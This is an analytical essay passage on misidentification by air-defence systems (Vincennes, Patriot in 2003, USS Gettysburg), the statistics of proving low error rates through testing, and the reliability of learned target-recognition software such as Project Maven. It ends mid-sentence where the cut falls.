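Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct reading would have saved Flight 655. A standing order told crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator on Vincennes had applied that label as the plane crossed the coast. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report, the label would have remained and the crew would probably have acted the same way. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and he also moved to have the order corrected.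 Taken literally, the order required crews to label all ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day as assumed enemies.

The ship had the correct data, but the people who needed it had to look for it in the middle of a fight, partly because of how the displays were designed. The large screens that the captain watched could show a track's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. Crowe wanted altitude added to those screens, and Fogarty wanted an IFF reader that followed the selected track automatically.

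Without the tapes, the crew's version might well have been accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe, in his first public account, said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. The investigation was also incomplete, because Fogarty's team never obtained the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage from Iran.

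### Patriot in the 2003 Iraq war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Tornado shootdown has the fuller public account, in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on a radar, from its flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The limits for this classification were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had.

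The battery's screen displayed a symbol for a missile coming straight at the crew, who were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, published on the Australian Army site The Cove, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's figure unless the crew noticed the symbol late. The crew requested identification in Mode IV and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any request during the flight.

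The battery also lacked the codes for Mode I, which every coalition aircraft was using. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power presumably couldn't have replied in any mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio. Although the British account calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning isolated from headquarters, people rather than software made the decision to launch.

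The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't tell from the screen whether the target was a real missile, and waiting would have been the wrong choice if it was.

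Much less is public about the F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot had taken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. This mistake is stranger, because jets and ballistic missiles fly so differently, and the board's unclassified summary doesn't explain it. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then attacked the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

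The board blamed the conditions in which Patriot operated as much as its software. In 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board gives the ratio of friendly to enemy flights as 4,000 to 1, though its figures work out to nearly 4,600 to 1. Both ratios understate the problem, because many batteries could observe the same flight. The board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

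Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate per sortie, about one in 20,000. But real threats were also very rare, and if the nine missiles and two aircraft were Patriot's only targets, 18% of its targets were friendly.

According to the Defense Science Board, Mode IV identification performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and air-defence systems shared little data with one another. The board also criticised an operating protocol that was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software, and recommended more human control over the major steps. SpaceNews summarised this as a finding that the Patriots had too much autonomy, but the board also accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design. A battery can't be largely automatic and under closer human control at the same time, so someone has to predict which kind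 of war it will be in.

Even Britain, a close ally of the United States, found the technical evidence hard to obtain. Its inquiry took a year, partly because American data was hard to get in a format compatible with British systems, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Aegis was involved in another misidentification in December 2024. USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, was escorting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ships had arrived seven days earlier and that the Houthi movement in Yemen had just fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group. The cruiser's crew then mistook two returning F/A-18s for more cruise missiles. They shot one down, and its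 crew ejected. The missile they fired at the other narrowly missed. Business Insider reports that they also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire.

The Navy published its findings a year later. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training with the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. It doesn't mention automation or describe what the ship's displays showed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds failed equipment to the causes. The causes in the Navy's summary make the case look like Vincennes, where people reached the wrong conclusion themselves, but it would be closer to Patriot if the equipment gave the crew bad data.

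### Misreading and deference

The Vincennes and Patriot accidents seem to support opposite conclusions about how much software should do. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, which suggests giving software a larger role, or at least improving the displays. In Kuwait, people deferred to a wrong classification, which suggests reducing the software's role. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers have since studied in experiments.

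Neither case fits its lesson very well. The identification operator on Vincennes read a real code, but the device made it easy to connect that code with the wrong aircraft. The Tornado's attackers did check by asking for identification, and they had little else to check against. The radar data was apparently sound in both cases. Vincennes had measured the airliner's climb correctly, and the Tornado's flight did fall within the limits of the rule. The error came in classifying the aircraft from those measurements, which people did on Vincennes and software did in the Tornado case. In both cases, silence also counted as evidence of hostility. The airliner's pilot was probably listening to another frequency, and the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power.

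The effect of automation also cannot be separated from that of other factors. The crews of Vincennes and the Patriot battery were expecting an attack and had minutes or less to respond to what looked like one. Gettysburg's crew had just been through an attack. Either a different division of work between people and software or another five minutes to decide might have changed the outcome.

The cases are also a biased sample. Investigations follow the loss of an aircraft, so they rarely record the times when an operator rejected a bad classification or software corrected a frightened crew. The correct judgement aboard USS Sides is a rare exception, and it is on record only because the crew of USS Vincennes made the wrong one. Without a count of such successes, nobody can tell from these accidents whether human supervisors prevent more errors than they cause.

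They do show that human approval is no guarantee, since people approved the launches against both Flight 655 and the Tornado.

### Does air defence prove that autonomy works?

If missile interceptors count as autonomous weapons, as Lundgren and Wood argue, armed forces have relied on such weapons for more than 40 years. That is a serious argument that autonomy can work, and Patriot's record in its main job in 2003, intercepting ballistic missiles, supports it. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board noted, however, that the missiles were relatively slow and didn't break up in flight, as Iraq's Scud missiles had in 1991.

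But much of this record comes from systems that people were supervising. If operators approved launches or stopped bad ones, the results reflect the crew and the software together. The successes also came against ballistic missiles, which give the rules a clear pattern to match. Patriot had no general air-defence role in that war, only missile defence and self-defence, yet it destroyed two friendly aircraft.

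Full automation might not have saved Flight 655, even with perfect radar data, because the outcome would have depended on the system's rules. Under the rule for high, fast tracks, the system would not have engaged an airliner at 13,000 feet and 385 knots. Under a rule to fire at any "assumed enemy" that kept approaching and ignored warnings, it would have shot the airliner down, because the standing order had already classed the aircraft as an assumed enemy. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

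The case for autonomy in air defence is therefore good where the target is a missile and weaker where it could be an aircraft. It transfers poorly to ground combat, because speed and altitude can distinguish a ballistic missile from an airliner but not an army truck from a farmer's, so software that attacks vehicles has to recognise them by their appearance.

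## How much testing would prove a low error rate: the argument since 1993

Suppose an army wants software that mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military target. The supplier tests the software on 1,000 civilian trucks and it makes no mistakes. Software with an error rate of one in 1,000 would still pass this test 37% of the time. The army can use elementary statistics to work out how many more trucks the test needs, but it is much harder to know whether trucks on a test range can represent the trucks in a war.

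### The limit after an error-free test

Let *p* be the probability of an error in one trial. If the trials are independent, the software completes *n* of them without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would give such a clean result less than a 5% chance. They call the largest value that remains the 95% upper limit, and it solves the equation

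(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to fellow surgeons who reported operating on more than 30 patients without complications.

Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and below 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. If one error occurs, the tester has to calculate how likely the software was to make one error or none, and the test needs more trials.

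| Errors during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

A single error raises the number of trials required by 58%. The tester also has to set the rules in advance. If a team plans 3,000 trials, sees one error and then extends the test to 4,700, software with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass, and would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

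Good software can also fail the test. If an army requires an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the software's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the software still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials. 3/*n* is also an upper limit, so the true rate may be far below it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises using it as an estimate of risk, partly because the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. An analyst who used 3/*n* as the estimate for each step of an engagement and combined the results would get a total risk much higher than the evidence supports.

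Short records prove very little. Even if all nine of Patriot's engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 succeeded, that rules out only failure rates above about 28%. (With so few trials 3/*n* is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

### The argument of 1993

Engineers can treat software failures as random events with a rate, even though software doesn't wear out. A program either handles a given situation correctly or it doesn't, but the situations arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too.

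In 1993 two papers used this reasoning to argue that ordinary testing can't show that the most critical software meets its required failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for a single failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

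Testers normally fix the faults they find, so they might hope to predict a program's future reliability from how it has improved so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as testers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet a reliability requirement like those for aircraft after testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

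*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same law of diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

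Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. The probability stays at 95% or higher for only about the next 53 hours.

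Neither paper claims that extremely reliable software can't exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even if engineers succeeded in building such software, they wouldn't know it until the product had been used a great deal.

Littlewood and Strigini noted that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civilian users, because they tolerate more risk from a system's own faults in exchange for protection against the enemy. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is a million times easier to test than one of 1 in a billion. Three thousand live missile firings would be out of the question for most buyers, but 3,000 images of trucks cost little. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that even sympathetic readers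 had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For recognition software, then, buyers can often afford enough trials, and the doubt is whether they are the right ones.

### What the trials have to be like

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials resemble the conditions of use, are independent of one another, and test the same software the army will use. Combat undermines all three assumptions.

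A program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Most products operate in environments that don't change in order to defeat them. An enemy changes vehicles, tactics and hiding places, partly in response to the weapons in use, so testers have no sample of the vehicles a weapon will encounter in a future war. Systems that recognise objects in images are especially sensitive to such changes, which engineers call distribution shift.

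Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to account for this problem. Their method, developed with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the probability that a system behaves safely in the kind of environment its designers modelled and, separately, the probability that a new environment fits that model. Reporting both is more honest than reporting a single number. But the second probability requires recordings of the system at work in the new environment, which an army may not have before the fighting starts. So far they have demonstrated the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

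Testers can fail to notice that their trials are not independent. If a supplier takes 100 images of each of 30 trucks, it has 3,000 images, but the images of each truck share its shape, paint, background and light. In the worst case, the software gets all 100 images of a truck right or all 100 wrong. The supplier then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

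Strictly speaking, any change to the software resets the count of trials to zero, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards without trouble. If a drone maker updates its software every week, a strict buyer would want 3,000 new trials each time. In practice, engineers assume that a small change has small effects, which is often true, but the earlier trials can't prove it.

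Some newer systems change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and keep a memory between tasks. As an agent accumulates memories, it becomes somewhat different from the system that was tested. The paper reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Its analysis leaves out older kinds of machine learning, so it doesn't apply directly to a seeker with fixed software, but it does apply to planning tools used earlier in the chain.

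### A hundred drones with one fault

The independence assumption matters in use as well as in testing, because weapons of the same type usually run the same software. Suppose an army launches 100 drones together, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. If their errors are independent, it should expect one wrong attack per launch. If all the errors instead come from one shared fault, which some unusual condition triggers on 1% of launches, each drone's error rate and the average number of wrong attacks stay the same, but all 100 drones attack the wrong object on those launches and none do on the rest.

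| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | practically zero | 1% |

An average error rate does not reveal a common-mode failure of this kind. When errors are scattered, a commander has some warning and a chance to stop using the weapon, but a shared fault can send the whole group at the wrong objects before anyone learns of the first mistake.

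A shared fault is also easy to miss in a test. If the army flies all 100 drones on one afternoon, there is a 99% chance that the triggering condition is absent and every drone performs perfectly. The army may then record 100 error-free trials, but they count as only one trial of the shared fault. To show that such a fault occurs on fewer than 1% of launches, the army would need about 300 launches under separately chosen conditions, and adding drones to each launch would not help.

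Using different software on different drones, or requiring two programs to agree before an attack, helps less than multiplying the programs' error rates would suggest. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, which were then tested on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

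Part of the reason is that people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, which would make errors coincide more often even if people made different mistakes. Suppose two programs each have an average error rate of 1%, so that independent errors would coincide in one case in 10,000. If all the errors fall in the hardest tenth of cases, where each program is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in one case in 1,000. Recognition programs that learned from the same pictures may do worse still. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using different versions brings some gain in reliability. But a buyer would need to know how large the gain is, and measuring it takes another long test.

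### What self-driving cars have shown

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same testing problem and have since partly overcome it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. In the United States in 2013, that rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, with each mile as a trial, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

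That is the easier case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take some 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Less severe events are more frequent, so testing for them takes far less driving. Showing that the rate of reported injuries was no higher than for human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote.

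Google's project became the company Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March, and its safety page lists about 271 million by the end of June. The cars therefore drove up to 50 million miles in three months, which is more than RAND's imaginary fleet would cover in two years. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

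These are the company's own figures, and they depend on the choice of human benchmark, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its size also explains why 271 million miles can be enough when Kalra and Paddock spoke of billions, because a large difference takes far fewer events to establish than a difference of 20%. Deaths are still too rare for the same confidence. At the 2013 human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a record of zero would fall just short of the 95% standard.

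The driving data required more than mileage. The cars worked in the same few cities day after day, among people who mostly wanted to avoid a collision. Police reports and state mileage records supplied the human benchmark in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study of the first 56.7 million miles. An American regulator makes companies report crashes, and Waymo times its updates to that schedule. (Waymo presumably changed its software many times along the way, so the total describes a series of versions and not the one now on the road.)

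No comparable public record exists for weapons. A peacetime army can't accumulate millions of real attack decisions, and exercises lack an enemy who is trying to survive. In war the decisions are real, but the results are harder to score than car crashes, because a burnt-out truck may lie behind enemy lines and the side that hit it may never learn who was inside. Armed forces also have reasons to keep the numbers of attacks and errors secret. Waymo collected its evidence by putting its system into service and counting the accidents. Testing a weapon that way would mean letting it attack the wrong people in order to measure how often it does so.

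### Getting more out of fewer trials

Simulation is the most popular answer to the shortage of trials. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing can work for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with more than a million years for a flight computer. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But such tests still leave doubt about the simulated environment and about the program that judges whether each result is correct.

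A million simulated runs measure the software's error rate only in the simulator. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out some real condition, such as a kind of smoke or a local type of lorry, that would make the software wrong 1% of the time. That possibility alone adds 1 in 2,000 to the expected error rate, and more simulated runs won't reduce it. Live trials can check the simulator, but even if 300 of them go as well as it predicted, the real error rate could still be 1%. Simulation is very useful for finding faults, because a single failure can reveal one. But it can't provide much stronger evidence of a low error rate than the live testing that supports the simulator.

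Another way to reduce the number of trials needed is to count what engineers already know about the weapon. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that when a test has produced no failures, analysts should use all the available information instead of a deliberately cautious formula. This is reasonable, because a weapon with a well-understood seeker and years of service deserves more trust than a new one with the same test result. In the simplest version of the calculation, earlier knowledge acts as extra error-free trials. An army that has run 3,000 trials without error and wants to claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000 must then justify counting its past experience as another 27,000.

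That experience has to come from a similar system, and Littlewood and Strigini found no agreed measure of similarity for software. A supplier's reputation is also weak evidence. If an observer knows only that a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous attempts, their formula puts the probability of success on the next attempt at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, this is 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the ninth system falls short.

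Testers can also divide the conditions of use into groups, or strata, and test each one separately. Suppose a program errs once in 10,000 cases in open country and once in 100 among buildings. If 5% of the test images show buildings, its average error rate in testing is about 1 in 1,700. If half the fighting takes place in towns, the rate in use is about 1 in 200. Separate tests would reveal the higher error rate among buildings. They also offer some protection against an enemy who chooses where to fight, because a program whose error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every group will also be below that rate in any mixture of them.

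This holds only if the list of groups is complete, and the list quickly becomes long. Three types of terrain, three of weather, three of light, three seasons and three viewing angles make 243 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, that is 729,000 trials. Testers can reduce the number by assuming that the effects of conditions such as rain and darkness simply add up, but then the result depends on that assumption.

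The last reply is that machines should be compared with people, who also make mistakes, rather than with perfection. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine may reduce the risk because surgeons are known to fail quite often. This standard is also easier to test. If human operators were wrong 2% of the time and a machine 1%, a test of about 1,000 trials would have an 80% chance of showing that the machine was better.

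This calculation depends on knowing the human error rate, which is usually unknown for attack decisions because accident investigations don't count the correct ones. A fair comparison would test people and software on the same cases, with the same sensors and time limits, and would need more trials because both error rates would be uncertain. It would also have to compare how errors cluster. A hundred copies of one program can all make the same mistake whenever the condition that triggers it arises, whereas a hundred separate crews with a 1% error rate will seldom all make the same mistake on the same day unless they share a faulty order or a faulty picture of the battlefield.

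## Recognising targets with learned vision, 2012 to 2026

Engineers have worked since the 1970s on software that recognises targets by their appearance, often using synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes how the engineer's role has shrunk. At first engineers modelled how radar waves scatter off a vehicle. Later they chose by hand the features that distinguish one vehicle from another, and now they mostly let software learn those features from examples.

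### Templates and trained networks

The simplest hand-built method is template matching. An engineer stores pictures of a tank from many angles as templates. The program compares each template with every part of a new image and reports a tank wherever the match is close enough. Anyone can inspect the templates and see why the program responded as it did. But a turned turret or a branch across the hull can prevent a match, and covering every such variation would take too many templates to be practical.

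A neural network is a long series of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, software runs labelled images through the network, compares each answer with the label and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Nobody programs in a description of what a tank looks like. In 2012 a network of this kind won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Most image recognition researchers soon switched to the method.

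Trained networks cope with far more variation than templates do, but they can rely on any feature that happens to separate the labelled classes. If every tank in the training images stands in a desert and every truck on a road, the network may partly learn to tell sand from asphalt. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, warns that something as simple as a new background colour could make an algorithm less effective. It says software must be trained on whatever variation its users expect in operation, which is hard to do for a war.

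### How a detector reaches a decision

A weapon needs a detector, which both finds and names objects in an image. For each candidate object, the detector returns a box around part of the image, a label such as "tank", and a score between 0 and 1. It then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, so the later steps of the engagement can't take account of an object that scores too low.

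Suppose a test image contains four tanks and the detector returns six boxes. The boxes scoring 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 contain tanks. The box scoring 0.80 contains a bus, and those at 0.40 and 0.30 contain a shed and a rock. The fourth tank gets no box. A detector's recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

| Threshold | Boxes kept | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
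| 0.50 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 6 | 50% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.50 finds another tank and adds the bus. Lowering it further only adds false alarms.

Researchers usually condense such a table into one number, average precision. To calculate its basic form, the tester goes down the list from the highest score, notes the precision each time another tank appears, counts zero for each tank that never appears, and averages these values. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69.

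Average precision is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but a weapon has to use one. A detector that finds only three-quarters of the tanks, with no false alarms, has an average precision of 0.75. So does a detector that finds every tank but is wrong in a quarter of its detections at every threshold. A weapon using the first would miss a quarter of the tanks, while a weapon using the second would attack one wrong object for every three tanks. Average precision also treats mistaking a bus for a tank the same as mistaking a rock for one. And because it depends only on the order of the scores, dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged, so it can't show whether detections scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

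*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) shows how far apart two detectors can be on this trade-off. The study tested detectors that accept any category a user types, using 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects. The best overall, OWLv2, correctly detected 21,408 objects, or 25% of the total, but produced 47,058 false alarms. Another, Grounding DINO, reached a precision of 93% with one form of prompt, which a supplier could truthfully advertise, but it found only 2.3% of the objects.

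These detectors had learned from ground-level photographs, and Tsourveloudis did not train them on aerial images, so the results are little guide to how a purpose-built military system would perform. They do show that settings suited to one kind of image can fail on another. *LEVIRDet* (2026), which presents a detector for satellite and aerial images covering 159 categories, likewise finds that generally recommended thresholds may suppress most detections in such images, while very low ones can let in many false alarms.

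### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described how an experimental target recognition program handled a new kind of picture. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data that a sensor had collected from a slanting angle. It then received data from a second sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time on the new data, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

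The drop in accuracy is an example of distribution shift, and the misplaced confidence is a failure of calibration. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, calls a detector calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it scores at 0.8 are correct. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the errors. He was probably right, because an operator can work around a program that gives its doubtful detections low scores, but has no reason to question a wrong detection scored at 0.9.

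The test is a weak measurement. The only public account is Simpson's, which gives neither the number of images nor the program's accuracy on the original sensor. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the poor result. Simpson said the program had been trained on the wrong data and thought the Air Force should continue with the technology.

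### Project Maven against human analysts

More figures exist for Project Maven, but they are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it now feeds a targeting platform used throughout the American armed forces. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the first algorithm, sent to the Middle East that December, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy within a week. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

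Both can be true if "80% accuracy" meant that the software found or correctly named 80% of the real objects, because most of its boxes could still have been false alarms.

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with people in 2024. In the figures repeated in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. The published figures don't include the number of images, how many other objects each mistook for tanks, or whether soldiers and Maven saw the same images for the same length of time. By 2026 Air Force Times was describing the comparison more loosely, applying the percentages to "objects" in general and the snow figure to bad weather and poor visibility.

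Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% therefore presumably comes from a later or separate comparison. In the same interview, she said that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert performed worse elsewhere. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% until the Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on its way to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the software.

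Retraining raised the scores again, so all these numbers describe versions that no longer exist. But the software was worst at the start of each new campaign, and the data to fix it came only from that campaign. A newer model could have the same problem.

The main evidence of current performance is official assurances. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. It has also written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. When asked about progress in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director cited a gain in speed, an 80% improvement in latency in a year. He also said the job is hard because an object of interest fills about 0.02%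 of a satellite image.

### Darkness, fog and unfamiliar ground

Public research on aerial detection from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly how such software fails, though it used civilian detectors. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. They trained each detector on clear daylight images, chose its threshold on similar images, and kept that threshold fixed, as a rescue team would have to. They then added simulated smoke, dust, rain, floodwater, blur and darkness at three strengths.

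On one of the two sets of images, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain. When the simulation removed about 95% of the light, equivalent to dim dusk, recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both sets. Average precision also collapsed, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the result. In 300 real night images, 2 of 759 people were detected.

The errors were also hard to predict. One detector's recall was 39% in smoke but 6% in dust, although both reduced contrast by nearly the same amount. Training on milder darkness raised recall at the darkest level by 6 to 19 percentage points, but did not help on the real night images.

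Vinaykumar and Kamasani, both of Flower Mound High School in Texas, have released their code and results, so others can check them. They used ordinary cameras. Thermal cameras and radar don't need daylight, so a recall of zero at dusk doesn't predict how a military seeker would perform. The more general finding is that the detectors gave no sign of failing. They stopped producing boxes rather than misplacing them, so their output for a frame full of people was the same as for an empty one.

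Missed detections matter most when a weapon's software checks for bystanders. Missing a tank may only waste a munition, but a system that holds fire when it detects civilians will not hold fire for a crowd it fails to detect. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied, so there is nothing to recalibrate. Their ordinary confidence scores worked well as a substitute only after being adjusted for regions of one size, and failed again when the size changed.

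Driving research has produced similar findings. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector trained on one collection of street images, whose errors on another collection were mostly missed objects. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that even modern aerial detectors lose accuracy in new regions, and that researchers can't tell why from existing test collections, because place, season and other conditions vary together in them.

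More varied training data is the obvious remedy, but much of it doesn't exist yet. According to *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a widely used set of 85,904 images for spotting drones contains no fog, falling rain or falling snow. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, and have improved drone detection when combined with a small amount of real data. But they differ from real images, which introduces another mismatch between training and use.

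### Whether a score of 0.9 means anything

A tester measures calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that turned out to be right. The usual summary, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) defines it, is the expected calibration error:

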